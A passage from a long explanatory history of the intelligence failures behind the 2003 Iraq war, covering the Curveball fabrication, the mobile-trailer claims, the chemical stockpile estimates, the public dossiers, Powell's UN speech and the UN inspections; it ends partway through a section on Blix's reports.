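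### Who questioned him

The BND questioned Curveball and would not let American officers see him, telling them that he refused to speak to Americans. He spoke in English and Arabic, the Germans translated his words into German, and the Americans translated the German into English. The text went to the human intelligence service of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent out almost 100 reports based on his statements between January 2000 and September 2001.

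An intelligence service normally vets a source by checking that he had the access he claims and asking what he stands to gain. According to *Case Study*, DIA officers did not try to vet Curveball. They saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought it was up to analysts to decide whether the information was good. Analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's weapons analysis centre, could check that his story was consistent and that the equipment might work, and they found the story detailed and plausible. But they could not tell from the reports whether he had been where he said, and a well-informed liar could have supplied the same technical detail.

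One American met Curveball before the war, a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA. The officer saw him in May 2000 to find out whether his body showed signs of exposure to a germ agent or vaccination against one, but the result was inconclusive. The officer noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, though the Germans had told the Americans that he spoke none.

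### How one source came to look like several

In the estimate, the agencies attributed the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". There were four:

| Source | Reports on mobile plants | What became of them |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 | CIA and DIA withdrew them in 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | One, in June 2001 | He took back his story in October 2003; DIA never corrected the report |
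| A man introduced by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile opposition group | One | DIA warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but left the report in circulation |
| A fourth source | One | The Iraq Survey Group could not confirm it |

Agreement between sources is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. If four independent sources each have a one-in-five chance of being wrong, the chance that all four are wrong is 0.2⁴, or about 1 in 600. If three of them are worthless, the chance of error goes back to one in five. More reports from the remaining source do not reduce it, because if he invented the programme, all his reports rest on the same invention. This calculation is crude, but it shows why readers who could not see the list of sources could not judge how strong the evidence from "multiple sources" was. The presidential commission noticed the same effect in the president's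 daily intelligence briefings, where repeated reports on one subject felt like confirmation even when they all came from one source.

The other evidence for Curveball's account was weak too. In December 2002 an aide to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, listed the reasons for trusting him. One was that imagery and other technical intelligence confirmed that places he had described existed. As a sceptical colleague had already pointed out, this showed only that he had been there, not what went on there. The aide also wrote that American contractors had replicated Curveball's design and that "it works". *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg later looked into this claim and concluded that only drawings existed and nobody had built even a mock-up.

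Analysts also explained away evidence against Curveball. In 2001 two foreign intelligence services pointed out that satellite images of one of his sites showed a wall across the path he said the trailers used. CIA analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellite surveillance. In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors showed that the production units were well hidden, and no one seems to have considered that the units might not exist.

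### The fabricator whose report stayed in use

The Iraqi National Congress source should have been the easiest to discard. Soon after DIA first debriefed him in February 2002, the CIA and a foreign service both judged that he was making things up, and in May DIA sent out a notice saying so. But it did not withdraw his report or attach the notice to the electronic copy. An analyst who came across the report had to remember the notice and recognise that it was about the same man, whom the report did not name. By July the report was back in use. It went into the October estimate and then into Powell's speech to the Security Council in February 2003. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended two meetings on the draft speech without realising that some of the material came from this source.

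The commission found that sources from the exile group had a "negligible" effect on the agencies' overall judgments, and the CIA found no link between the group and Curveball. But the fabricated report helped make it seem that other sources had confirmed Curveball's claims.

### Where the warnings stopped

The CIA's biological weapons analysts had seen warnings about Curveball before the estimate but kept relying on him. In early 2001 the Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service wrote that it was inclined to believe much of his account, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

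Around the end of September 2002, Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, asked a German intelligence representative over lunch for access to Curveball. By Drumheller's account, the German replied that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that his service would deny all this in public. But Prados relates that Tenet wrote that the German later denied using the word "fabricator" and said he had warned only that nobody could verify the information. Drumheller told his superiors, his staff and WINPAC about the lunch but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence.

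On 19 December McLaughlin's aide held a meeting to settle the question. Margaret Henoch, who worked under Drumheller, argued that nobody had vetted Curveball, and that his information had improved suspiciously over time, then dwindled once he had permission to stay in Germany. The WINPAC analyst replied that the information was detailed, technically accurate and confirmed by another source. The aide sided with the analyst, whom he considered the expert on the case. He opened his summary with an "exhaustive review" that had found Curveball credible, and mentioned the doubts later.

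The argument resumed in January, when a draft of Powell's speech circulated at the CIA. On 27 January the agency's station in Germany cabled that the BND had not been able to verify Curveball's reporting. Drumheller's office emailed McLaughlin's aide that the Germans "cannot vouch for the validity of the information". Drumheller says he also told McLaughlin in person that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that McLaughlin answered, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin remembers no such meeting. The night before the speech, Tenet called Drumheller for a phone number. Drumheller says he warned him about the German reporting during the call and that Tenet, exhausted, said "yeah, yeah". Tenet says the subject never came up.

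The commission could not establish whose account of these conversations was right. It was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form, though perhaps not the full case against Curveball, and it observed that the criticism softened as it moved up the agency and when people wrote it down. The written record is damaging even without the conversations. McLaughlin's office had an email saying that the Germans would not stand behind the information. Two days before the speech, his aide asked for another check with the stations abroad, but the worries he listed were about Curveball's whereabouts and what might happen if reporters reached him.

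The commission found no evidence that CIA leaders told Powell any of this, although he and his staff had spent days at the agency's headquarters trying to remove weak material from his speech. On 5 February he told the Security Council that other sources had corroborated an eyewitness account of the mobile plants.

### The trailers

Two discoveries after the invasion seemed at first to prove Curveball right. Kurdish troops found a trailer carrying a steel vessel, pumps and gas cylinders in northern Iraq in April 2003, and American troops found a second, incomplete one in Mosul. In a joint paper published on 28 May, the CIA and DIA called the trailers "the strongest evidence to date" of a biological weapons programme (USINFO, *CIA Report Details Iraqi Mobile Biological Weapons Labs*, 2003).

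Much of the argument depended on the chemical engineer known as Curveball. In the paper, the CIA described the first trailer as "strikingly similar" to what he had told it, and acknowledged that Powell's account had come mainly from him. Lawrence Journal-World's *Iraqi trailers called strongest evidence of biological weapons* adds that he had identified photographs of the trailers. So the CIA relied on Curveball to identify the trailers, then treated them as confirmation of his account.

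Nine technical experts had inspected the trailers in Baghdad on 25 and 26 May. Their preliminary findings, sent out the day before the joint paper appeared, contradicted it. They concluded in DIA's *Technical Engineering Exploitation of Iraqi Suspect BW-Associated Trailers* (2003) that the equipment could not be a mobile biological plant as it stood. With changes it might have supported some inefficient fermentation, but it seemed designed to make a gas by chemical reaction, and they could not rule out hydrogen. The officials who briefed reporters on the joint paper said they had considered hydrogen and dismissed it. Tests found no trace of any germ agent. The CIA's explanation, quoted in The Washington Times (2003), was that the Iraqis had probably "thoroughly decontaminated" the vehicle.

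The Iraq Survey Group decided that the trailers were for making hydrogen after all. Its annexes, starting with *Bulk BW Agents*, go through the first trailer part by part. The vessel had no stirrer, no supply of sterile air and no proper instruments for monitoring a culture. Even a working fermenter of that size would have made only about 100 litres of concentrated agent a week, too little to fill one missile warhead. But the trailer did have a scoop for loading powder, a powerful cooling system, spark-resistant lights and a lightning arrestor. Aluminium powder, sodium hydroxide and water react to give off hydrogen and a lot of heat, leaving aluminium hydroxide, which the investigators found in the bottom of the vessel.

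The hydrogen was for weather balloons used by the artillery of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force. The investigators obtained the contract and the test papers, including complaints from the artillery that the trailer was too bulky. The manufacturer had listed a hydrogen production station in a declaration to UN inspectors in December 2002.

### How Curveball's account fell apart

In the summer and autumn of 2003 CIA analysts went to Iraq to vet Curveball, which nobody had done earlier. His former supervisors, friends and relatives told them that his office had fired him in 1995, the year he said its secret programme began. His family said he had been abroad at the time of the supposed accident in 1998. The engineers he had named as designers of the mobile plants did not know who he was. By the end of October the analysts were telling the head of the Iraq Survey Group that his reporting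 was "all false". CIA managers took longer to accept this, partly because they feared having to reverse themselves again if new evidence turned up. Travel records obtained by January 2004 convinced most of the remaining analysts.

The Germans finally gave the CIA access to Alwan in March 2004. Interviewers confronted him with the images of the six-foot wall, and he could not or would not explain it. In May the CIA formally declared his reporting a fabrication. It suspected he had lied to get permanent asylum. In February 2011 Alwan admitted to the *Guardian* that he had made up the story, and said he did it to help bring down Saddam's government.

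The Iraq Survey Group identified nearly ninety people with a possible connection to the source's story and questioned more than sixty. All denied that mobile plants had existed, though some were evasive. At one site, the investigators established that the wall had been up by 1997, when a unit was supposedly inside. At another, the warehouse doors were too low for the trailers the source had described. Some other sites could have held such vehicles, and looters had destroyed one. The investigators could not prove from the buildings alone that no mobile plant had ever existed, so they concluded only that an exhaustive search had found no evidence of one.

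### How the chemical figure reached 500 tons

The chemical estimate had no central source like Curveball. In the October document, the agencies admitted to having "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile, but in the same sentence they said it was probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly as much as 500, much of it added in the past year.

*Case Study* shows where the numbers came from. In 1999 the agencies estimated that Iraq held between 10 and 100 tons of agent, because its accounts did not add up. They thought it could make another 200 tons from precursors, the ingredients of chemical agents, whose fate it had not proved. They still gave the range of 10 to 100 tons in early 2002, but in October they raised it to between 100 and 500 tons. Even if Iraq had 100 tons and made all 200 more, the total would be only 300. Analysts based the upper limit on the size of the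 stockpile before the Gulf War and on how much agent Iraq had the means to deliver. Those are reasonable ways to cap a guess, but nobody had counted or seen 500 tons of agent.

A month later the agencies conceded that they had "almost no information on the size, composition, or location" of the stockpile, but in January 2003 they repeated the range of 100 to 500 tons.

### Why a gap in the books is not a weapon

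Inspectors estimate what remains by a simple subtraction called a material balance:

*remaining stock = amount made or imported − amount used − amount destroyed − amount lost or decayed*

Each of the figures on the right has its own error, and all the errors carry into the answer. If a country made about 1,000 tons of agent, give or take 5 per cent, and got rid of all of it, its records could still show 50 tons missing. The answer can also change when a figure is corrected, even if nothing has happened to the weapons. In July 1998 inspectors in Iraq found air force papers showing that Iraq had fired far fewer chemical munitions in its 1980s war with Iran than people had thought. This lowered the "used" figure and so raised the number of weapons that might be left, although nobody had found any more weapons.

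The bombs that Iraq made for germ agents show how hard it is to account for missing stocks. The Iraq Survey Group's *Biological Warfare* gives two versions of what happened to the 200 casings. Iraq gave the first to UN inspectors in the 1990s. Mahmud Bilal, the scientist who had been in charge of destroying the bombs, gave the second after the invasion.

| | Iraq's account in the 1990s | Bilal's later account |
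|---|---|---|
| Filled bombs destroyed at al-Aziziyah | 157 | 133 or 134 |
| Empty casings destroyed at al-Muthanna | 37 | 60 or 61 |
| Faulty casings thrown in a river | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 200 | 199 to 201 |

Diggers had recovered the remains of about 132 bombs at al-Aziziyah. About 25 bombs full of germ agent were missing on the first account, and hardly any on the second. Bilal said the figure of 157 had come from an officer's diary and was wrong. UN records show 58 casings destroyed at al-Muthanna, which is much closer to his number than to 37, although only 30 of the casings there had the markings of a germ bomb. The Iraq Survey Group left the question open and noted that any surviving bomb would probably contain only degraded agent.

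Iraq's dishonesty made all this worse, and the inspectors were right not to trust its figures. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had probably failed to declare thousands of litres of anthrax it made before the Gulf War. In 1991 staff of the germ weapons programme dumped some deactivated anthrax within sight of one of Saddam's palaces. They were too frightened of the regime to admit this, and they hid it from the UN until some months after the invasion. No UN inspector could have accepted Iraq's anthrax account with that lie in it, even though the lie was hiding a disposal site. The Survey Group saw only a very small chance that Iraq had kept any of the undeclared anthrax until 2003.

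Gaps in Iraq's records were therefore weaker evidence than the agencies thought. The records would have had gaps whether Iraq had hidden weapons or had destroyed them in secret and kept poor records. The discrepancies were a good reason to keep inspecting. But to conclude that the missing material still existed, the agencies needed evidence they would expect only if Iraq had kept it.

### Tanker trucks and extra satellite pictures

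Analysts thought they had found signs of chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. Satellite pictures showed trucks moving material in and out of about 11 ammunition depots and other suspect sites. Some of the trucks were "Samarra-type" tankers, which Iraq had regularly used with chemical shipments in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War. The pictures also showed freshly graded soil and what looked like special security.

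From the tankers, they inferred that the shipments were chemical. Because there were so many shipments, they reasoned that Iraq must already have distributed chemical weapons to its forces, and so must have restarted production within the past year. The whole argument depended on what was in the trucks. But tankers can also carry water or stand by in case of fire at an ammunition depot, and the agency that analysed the imagery had cautioned that pictures alone could not prove a chemical link. After the war, the agency used inspections and interviews with former commanders to re-examine al-Musayyib, one of the sites with the strongest signs, and concluded that the activity was ordinary maintenance and supply.

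The commission also found that analysts may have mistaken an increase in satellite coverage for an increase in truck traffic. Before 2001, American satellites over Iraq had mainly supported the patrols of the no-fly zones. Coverage of suspected weapons sites more than doubled in 2001 and 2002, with a big expansion in March 2002, when analysts began to see more truck movements. Many of them did not know that coverage had increased. Photographing a depot every week instead of every month will show more trucks even if the traffic stays the same. Al-Musayyib had no regular coverage before March 2002, so analysts had no earlier level of activity to compare with.

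The commission's formal finding was that the apparent increase "may have been the result of increased imagery collection". In another passage it stated outright that the Iraqis were not using the trucks more often and the Americans were just taking more pictures, which is partly why the finding is often repeated as though the commission had proved it. The cautious version is better supported, because some of the other sites had been under regular watch for years and more traffic there could have been real. A proper test would compare the number of trucks per picture at those sites before and after March 2002. Neither result would support the chemical claim, since even a real increase in water tankers is not evidence of nerve gas.

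### The witnesses on chemical weapons

The agencies also had some informants on chemical weapons, but rated none of the informants' reports highly reliable. One defector claimed that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon, which analysts recognised as absurd. They also doubted his story of mobile laboratories making tons of the nerve agent VX, but they accepted his claim that Iraq had learned to keep VX stable in storage. Another source reported a castor oil factory that could make sarin, a nerve agent. Castor beans yield the poison ricin, not sarin. Analysts knew this and decided that he must have meant a plant that could make both. It is sometimes fair to correct a confused witness, but this correction made his report fit what the analysts already believed.

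The Iraq Survey Group searched two truck sites in depth, the two that had looked most suspicious before the war, and found no chemical weapons at either. It interviewed 30 of about 60 leading chemical weapons scientists, and all denied doing any such work since 1990. The agencies had treated Iraq's growing capacity to make chlorine as suspicious in their estimate because they thought its civilian needs were already met. The investigators found a nationwide chlorine shortage and plants too corroded to supply a weapons programme.

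Some of the CIA's chemical analysts had wondered before the war whether the big stockpile existed, but the reports of hidden germ factories helped persuade them that it did. One analyst told the commission that much of their confidence about chemical weapons "was built on the BW [biological warfare] confidence", which had come mostly from Curveball.

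## How cautious estimates became public certainty

In early September 2002, with Congress about to debate a war, US intelligence agencies had never written a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons. They produced one by the start of October. It relied on the weak evidence about tubes, tanker trucks and mobile plants, but it also contained hedges and dissents that would have warned a careful reader. The version released to the public left out many of these. The British government's claims became more certain in a similar way, as did several of the claims Colin Powell took to the Security Council in February 2003.

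### An estimate in three weeks

Senator Richard Durbin wrote to George Tenet on 9 September to ask for an estimate and an unclassified summary for the public. Three more senators made similar requests over the next eight days. When Senator Richard Lugar pointed out at a hearing that the president had no such document, Tenet replied that he saw the president six mornings a week. Tenet ordered the estimate anyway, and the agencies finished it on 1 October, although estimates usually take months.

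Some of the caution in the intelligence agencies' estimate was lost before anyone was writing for the public. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's 2004 report, describes several analysts' complaints about the rush. One from the State Department said that the key judgments, the summary at the front, did not properly reflect the text behind them, and that many readers never get past the summary. A CIA biological weapons analyst gave the example of a flat statement in the key judgments, "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons", which she thought should have begun with "we assess that".

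The committee did not blame the rush for the main errors, and most of the analysts said more time would not have changed their conclusions. That seems right, because much of the text came from earlier papers and Curveball's story would still have been false if the analysts had taken until December.

### What the confidence levels meant

The agencies sorted some of their conclusions by confidence in a separate box, which the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints. They had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, that it was continuing its weapons programmes, and that they were not detecting parts of those programmes. They had moderate confidence that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. They had low confidence in their ability to judge when Saddam would use his weapons,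 whether he would secretly attack the United States, and whether he would share weapons with al-Qaeda if he became desperate.

These labels described how sure the agencies were, not how much direct evidence they had. The agencies claimed high confidence while admitting they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes. A reader who saw only the label might reasonably have assumed that somebody had found the weapons.

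The agencies were also surest about what Iraq had and least sure about what it would do. The argument that the United States had to act quickly depended heavily on those least certain predictions.

### From the secret text to the white paper

On 4 October, a week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force, the CIA published an unclassified white paper on the same subject. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later set the two texts side by side. Four of the judgements changed like this:

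| | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of mustard and three nerve agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" of chemical agents, "probably including" those four |
| Chemical stocks | "Although we have little specific information", probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons", with no mention of how little the agencies knew |
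| Biological weapons | "We judge" that Iraq has some agents and could deliver them by several means | Iraq has them and could deliver them, "including potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |
| Small unmanned aircraft | Probably meant to deliver biological agents; Air Force intelligence disagrees | "Most analysts" think they are probably meant for this; no mention of the Air Force |

The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) counts five findings that were qualified with "we judge" or "we assess" in the classified estimate but appeared without those words in the public white paper. The white paper also left out the box listing the analysts' confidence levels.

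The missing dissents mattered at least as much, because the dissenters were the specialists. Air Force intelligence was mainly responsible for analysing unmanned aircraft, and it thought the small size of Iraq's new one suggested it was for reconnaissance. On the aluminium tubes, the public learned that "most intelligence specialists" thought they were for centrifuges and that "some" did not. The classified text at least named the Energy Department as a dissenter. But its "most agencies" meant four, two of which collected signals and images rather than weighing all the evidence. The agencies that weighed all the evidence split two to two.

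The official in charge of the white paper told the Senate committee that he had removed "we" purely for reasons of style. Work on the paper had begun in May at the request of a National Security Council committee, and he did not know whether it would carry the agencies' name. If it did not, "we" would refer to nobody. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear that everything below it was a judgment.

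He may well have been sincere, but the agencies could have avoided "we" without removing the uncertainty. In a 1998 white paper on Iraq, they used "we" only once and still wrote "Iraq probably" and "the evidence strongly suggests". Style also cannot explain the added words about the American homeland. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports that neither Tenet nor the official who had overseen the estimate could say who added them.

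Those words were especially misleading because the agencies left out a judgment from the classified text. They had judged that Saddam was holding back from terrorist attacks on the United States for the time being, but would probably attempt them if he feared an imminent attack that threatened his regime. Officials omitted this partly because the white paper was supposed to cover only what Iraq possessed, and partly because they did not want to let Saddam know how they read his thinking. Both reasons are respectable, but the public read that Iraq might strike the United States without learning that an American attack was one of the things most likely to provoke it.

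Nearly all the changes to hedges and dissents made the case look firmer. Senator John D. Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, slightly overstated this when he said that all the changes went towards greater danger. As the Carnegie Endowment points out, the agencies also cut some alarming material, including a judgement that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents.

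### The British dossier

Tony Blair announced on 3 September 2002 that his government would publish what it knew about Iraq's weapons. John Scarlett, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, took charge of producing the dossier. It came out on 24 September with a foreword by Blair, who addressed the House of Commons the same day. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), chaired by Sir John Chilcot, later compared Blair's words with the intelligence committee's:

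| | The committee's text in the dossier | Blair's foreword or speech |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Iraq had continued to produce "agents" | Intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq had continued to produce "weapons" |
| Nuclear purchases | Iraq had attempted to buy useful items | Iraq "has bought or attempted to buy" them |
| Time needed for a bomb | No bomb while sanctions worked; one to two years if Iraq got both fissile material and other essential parts from abroad | "A year or two" if Iraq bought fissile material |

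An agent is only the poison, and a country also needs a working shell, bomb or warhead to have a weapon. The nuclear claim departed further from the intelligence. In August, a Defence Intelligence Staff study that Blair read had described Iraq's work on nuclear weapons as research "at a theoretical level". In the foreword, Blair wrote that Saddam's continuing efforts to develop nuclear weapons were beyond doubt.

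Some changes came very late. A draft of Blair's speech dated 23 September called the intelligence "extensive and detailed", and by the next day it was also "authoritative". Lord Butler said in 2007 that the material could not justify this description. Somebody also added "missing" to a passage on chemicals and munitions that inspectors had listed as unaccounted for, which suggested that they still existed.

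### Forty-five minutes

The dossier's most famous claim was that some of Iraq's WMD could be "ready within 45 minutes of an order to use them". Blair wrote this in the foreword, as quoted by The Herald, and did not explain which weapons he meant.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence describes a September 2002 report from a foreign service, very probably the same intelligence. According to that report, Iraq needed an average of 20 minutes to move chemical and biological munitions into place for an attack, and 45 at most. Those times could describe troops fetching shells from a nearby store, and they reveal nothing about how far the weapons could travel. In the Commons, however, the opposition leader Iain Duncan Smith cited the 45 minutes while arguing that Iraq threatened Britain, and went on to its missiles with a range of 650 kilometres. (They could not have come close to Britain.)

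As the Iraq Inquiry observed, an artillery shell full of mustard gas is a battlefield weapon, while a long-range missile with a chemical warhead is a weapon of terror. Calling both WMD hid the difference. The dossier also left out a report, known to the Joint Intelligence Committee, that Iraq had "lost" the ability to develop warheads that would spread these agents effectively and would need six months to solve the problem. One report does not settle much, but readers would have thought differently about the 45-minute claim if they had seen it. The Iraq Inquiry quotes the government's later concession that its presentation of the claim "allowed speculation as to its exact meaning".

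### Brian Jones's objection

Brian Jones, the chief WMD specialist on the Defence Intelligence Staff, put his reservations about the dossier in writing on 19 September 2002, five days before its publication. The chemical weapons expert on his team did the same the next day. Specialists on the staff thought the drafters had stated some judgements with too much certainty.

Jones's superiors did not pass this on. Air Marshal Joe French, the Chief of Defence Intelligence, agreed the text at the Joint Intelligence Committee's meeting on 19 September, and the inquiry found no evidence that the other members knew of the written objections. The drafters had also used a report that Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) issued on 11 September. The inquiry concluded that MI6 should have shown it to the relevant defence staff experts, who could then have advised their managers. MI6 withdrew the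 report in July 2003, after failing to substantiate the source. The Federation of American Scientists describes Jones's later book about the episode, *Failing Intelligence*, as a record of his mostly unsuccessful attempts to register his doubts.

### What Butler and Chilcot concluded

Butler's review said the dossier had not made the intelligence committee's warnings about the evidence clear enough, and called this a "serious weakness". The review also judged that publishing in the committee's name had led people to rely on the intelligence more than was justified. It advised governments to keep assessment and advocacy separate in future.

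Chilcot's inquiry went further on the foreword, concluding that the intelligence had not established Blair's claims beyond doubt and that the Joint Intelligence Committee should have made this clear. The inquiry did not question Blair's sincerity, and it found no evidence that his office had improperly influenced the dossier's text. His office had sought the committee's views on the foreword and expected it to raise any concerns. The inquiry thought it unlikely that Parliament or the public would have distinguished the prime minister's beliefs from the committee's judgements.

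### Powell's speech

Powell's speech of 5 February 2003 began as a CIA response to Iraq's December 2002 declaration. The National Security Council sent back an early draft because it had less detail than the October estimate. On 24 January it asked for more because the nuclear case looked weak. Four days later the CIA's drafters learned that Powell would give the speech. He spent several days going through the text with them at CIA headquarters.

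On 31 January the State Department's own intelligence analysts sent Colin Powell a review of his draft UN speech. They rated some arguments from one to five stars, with five for a "smoking gun", and marked many others as weak. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence counted 38 items that the analysts considered weak or unsubstantiated. The drafters removed or fixed 28 of them. On 3 February the analysts called the new draft "vastly improved" but listed seven of the worst remaining problems. By the committee's count, the drafters dealt with three.

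The Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell's U.N. Speech on Iraq* reports that the material cut from Powell's speech included a photograph of an Iraqi with marks on his arm, supposedly evidence of biological experiments on people. Powell also left out a line from the CIA's draft saying that an aluminium tube would bend out of shape if he rolled it under his hand. Energy Department engineers later told senators that the claim was untrue.

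The Intercept's *Lie After Lie* (2018) compares the analysts' comments with the speech to show which disputed claims remained. Powell told the Council that Iraqi agents were driving secret files around the countryside in cars and that Iraq was holding a dozen experts under house arrest. The analysts had called both claims "highly questionable". He also said that "we know from sources" that a missile brigade had hidden biological warheads in western Iraq. The analysts had objected to that claim and to stating informants' reports as fact, and the agencies could show the Senate committee only one report supporting the claim.

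Powell also kept the claim that the tubes' tolerances far exceeded American requirements for comparable rockets, although State Department analysts had pointed to an American 70-mm rocket made of the same alloy with similar tolerances. The CIA preferred to compare the tubes with a different rocket that had looser tolerances. The analysts had suggested saying instead that the tolerances of Iraq's own rocket were suspiciously tight, a milder claim they could accept.

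The wording slipped several times in Powell's account of al-Musayyib, the depot where satellites had photographed trucks in the spring of 2002:

- The CIA had told the speechwriters that evidence of movement at the site went back to 1999. They turned this into at least three years of moving chemical weapons.
- Imagery analysts had reported that grading the soil was a common fire precaution but could also hide traces of chemicals. Powell said that Iraq had done it to conceal chemical evidence.
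- An informant had described possible chemical materials moving between August and November. Powell said that the informant had confirmed the movement of chemical weapons at the time of the pictures, which was months earlier.

Powell went beyond the evidence more directly when he misquoted a recorded conversation between two Iraqi officers, turning an order to look for forbidden ammunition into an order to hide it. He quoted one officer telling the other to "clean out all of the areas" and "make sure there is nothing there". In the State Department's own translation, the officer says only that he had sent a message to inspect the scrap areas and the abandoned areas.

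The State Department's analysts did not know about the doubts over Curveball and did not challenge the claim about mobile biological plants in their review. The American officer who had met him read the draft and wrote to the deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force on 4 February, objecting to all four sources on the plants. The deputy chief replied that the war would happen "regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". He later told the committee that he had got this impression from the newspapers, and that he took no action because he thought the CIA's biological weapons analysts already knew about the objections.

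Powell assured the Council that "solid sources" supported every statement, and the CIA had agreed to all the intelligence in the final draft. The committee later concluded that much of what the agency had supplied or cleared was "overstated, misleading, or incorrect".

### Why secrecy made correction hard

Members of Congress could refer in public to the white paper but not to the secret text that qualified it. Outsiders knew even less, because they could not see how many sources supported a claim or which experts had rejected it.

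Officials argued against naming the dissenting agencies because if Iraq learned that an American agency believed the tubes were for rockets, it would know that this was a credible cover story. But Iraq had already declared matching tubes as rocket parts in 1996, and the white paper disclosed that some specialists thought the new ones were for conventional weapons. Omitting the Energy Department's name therefore hid very little from Iraq, but it prevented American readers from learning that the government's nuclear experts were among the dissenters.

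In Britain, Blair told the Commons that people would have to take some of the dossier on the "good faith of our intelligence services". When the Liberal Democrat leader, Charles Kennedy, asked whether the published evidence was sufficient, Blair said he preferred the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessment to the Iraqi regime's. Most people would have agreed, but Blair had turned a question about evidence into a choice of whom to trust.

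On 2 October Iraq published a detailed rebuttal of the dossier, stating that it had no chemical or biological weapons and that UN inspectors had tagged equipment at several of the suspect plants. British officials thought the rebuttal contained a lot of rhetoric and little detail, and attributed its denials to an "attitude of denial". The Iraq Inquiry noted that nobody had considered the risk Iraq was taking by making specific claims that inspectors might soon disprove. Iraq's record of lying was a good reason not to believe the rebuttal, but the specific claims were worth checking.

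Even when the agencies corrected themselves, the public did not necessarily find out. In the October estimate they wrote that Iraq's attempt to buy mapping software of the United States "strongly suggests" that it was considering drone missions there. The CIA already had information that the buyer might have ordered it by mistake. One of its analysts proposed deleting "strongly", but the suggestion reached the responsible official only after the agencies' leaders had approved the text. In January 2003 the agencies softened the claim in another estimate, and three of them added that the attempted purchase did not necessarily show an intention to attack the United States. By then President Bush had warned of Iraqi drones in a televised speech, and Powell mentioned them again in February.

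According to the National Security Archive, the White House published extracts from the October estimate in July 2003, four months after the invasion, and the CIA released a further version in June 2004.

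## What the inspectors found and why it did not stop the war

While Powell was preparing his speech, UN inspectors were in Iraq, visiting the kinds of places he would describe. They worked there from 27 November 2002 to 17 March 2003 and found no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They came close to clearing Iraq only on nuclear weapons, though people often remember them as having cleared it entirely. ElBaradei reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Blix never told the Security Council that Iraq was free of chemical and biological weapons. He complained about Iraq's cooperation, privately suspected that it was hiding something, and said the work would take months more.

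### Sixteen weeks of inspections

By mid-February UNMOVIC had about 100 inspectors in Iraq and the IAEA had 15. They could go anywhere without notice. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry (2010) that the head of a team would tell the Iraqis the evening before what time he was leaving but not where he was going, and an Iraqi official known as a minder would come along. The inspectors once had to wait about a quarter of an hour at Saddam's palaces, but Iraq never turned them away, though it had often turned UNSCOM away.

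Iraqi officials could still see which road a convoy took and telephone ahead. In Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*, given in June 2003, Blix said that a few hours' warning would be enough to hide papers or vials, but not to dismantle a missile programme or move a lot of chemical weapons.

The figures below come from the inspectors' reports to the Security Council, except the final totals, which come from Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

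| | Reported 27 January | Reported 7 March | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNMOVIC inspections | About 300, at more than 230 sites | More than 550, at about 350 sites (to the end of February) | 731, at 411 sites |
| IAEA inspections | 139, at about 106 sites | 218, at 141 sites | 237, at 148 sites |
| Private interviews with UNMOVIC | 11 requested, none granted | 38 requested, 10 granted | 54 requested, 14 held |
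| Al Samoud 2 missiles destroyed | None | 34 | 72 |

The interviews went worst. Most of the scientists would speak only with a minder in the room or a tape recorder running, so that they could prove they had given nothing away. UNMOVIC refused to interview anyone on those terms, but the IAEA went ahead, reasoning that it could check what people said against other sources. American officials pressed Blix to take scientists abroad with their families, up to a dozen relatives each. He doubted that this would help, because a large Iraqi family would still have members at home for the regime to punish.

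### What turned up

The inspectors did find things that Iraq should not have had. On 16 January they discovered a dozen empty warheads for chemical rockets in a bunker south-west of Baghdad. The bunker was fairly new, so somebody had moved the warheads there in the past few years. Blix wondered at the time whether they were part of a much larger hidden stockpile. By 2010 he had decided that his teams had probably been finding the remnants of a stockpile that was long gone.

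Inspectors found some 3,000 pages of documents in a scientist's home, many of them about enriching uranium with lasers. They also found 231 illegal missile engines, aircraft fuel tanks with modifications that might suit spraying germs or chemicals, and a litre or less of an ingredient for mustard gas.

The most important find was a weapon that Iraq had declared. The Al Samoud 2 missile had flown about 183 kilometres in a test, exceeding the 150-kilometre limit. Iraqi officials argued that the missile was legal, but a panel of international experts unanimously disagreed, and Blix ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles. Iraq began doing so on 1 March. "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks," Blix told the Council six days later.

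These were real violations, and Blix said so, but he thought some violations mattered more than others. None of these finds was a chemical or biological weapon ready for use, let alone the hundreds of tons of agent in the October estimate.

### Three reports to the Security Council

Blix's report of 27 January was the harshest. He said Iraq was cooperating rather well on process, such as access to sites, but badly on substance, which meant answering the open questions about old weapons. Iraq's 12,000-page declaration seemed to contain no new evidence on those questions.

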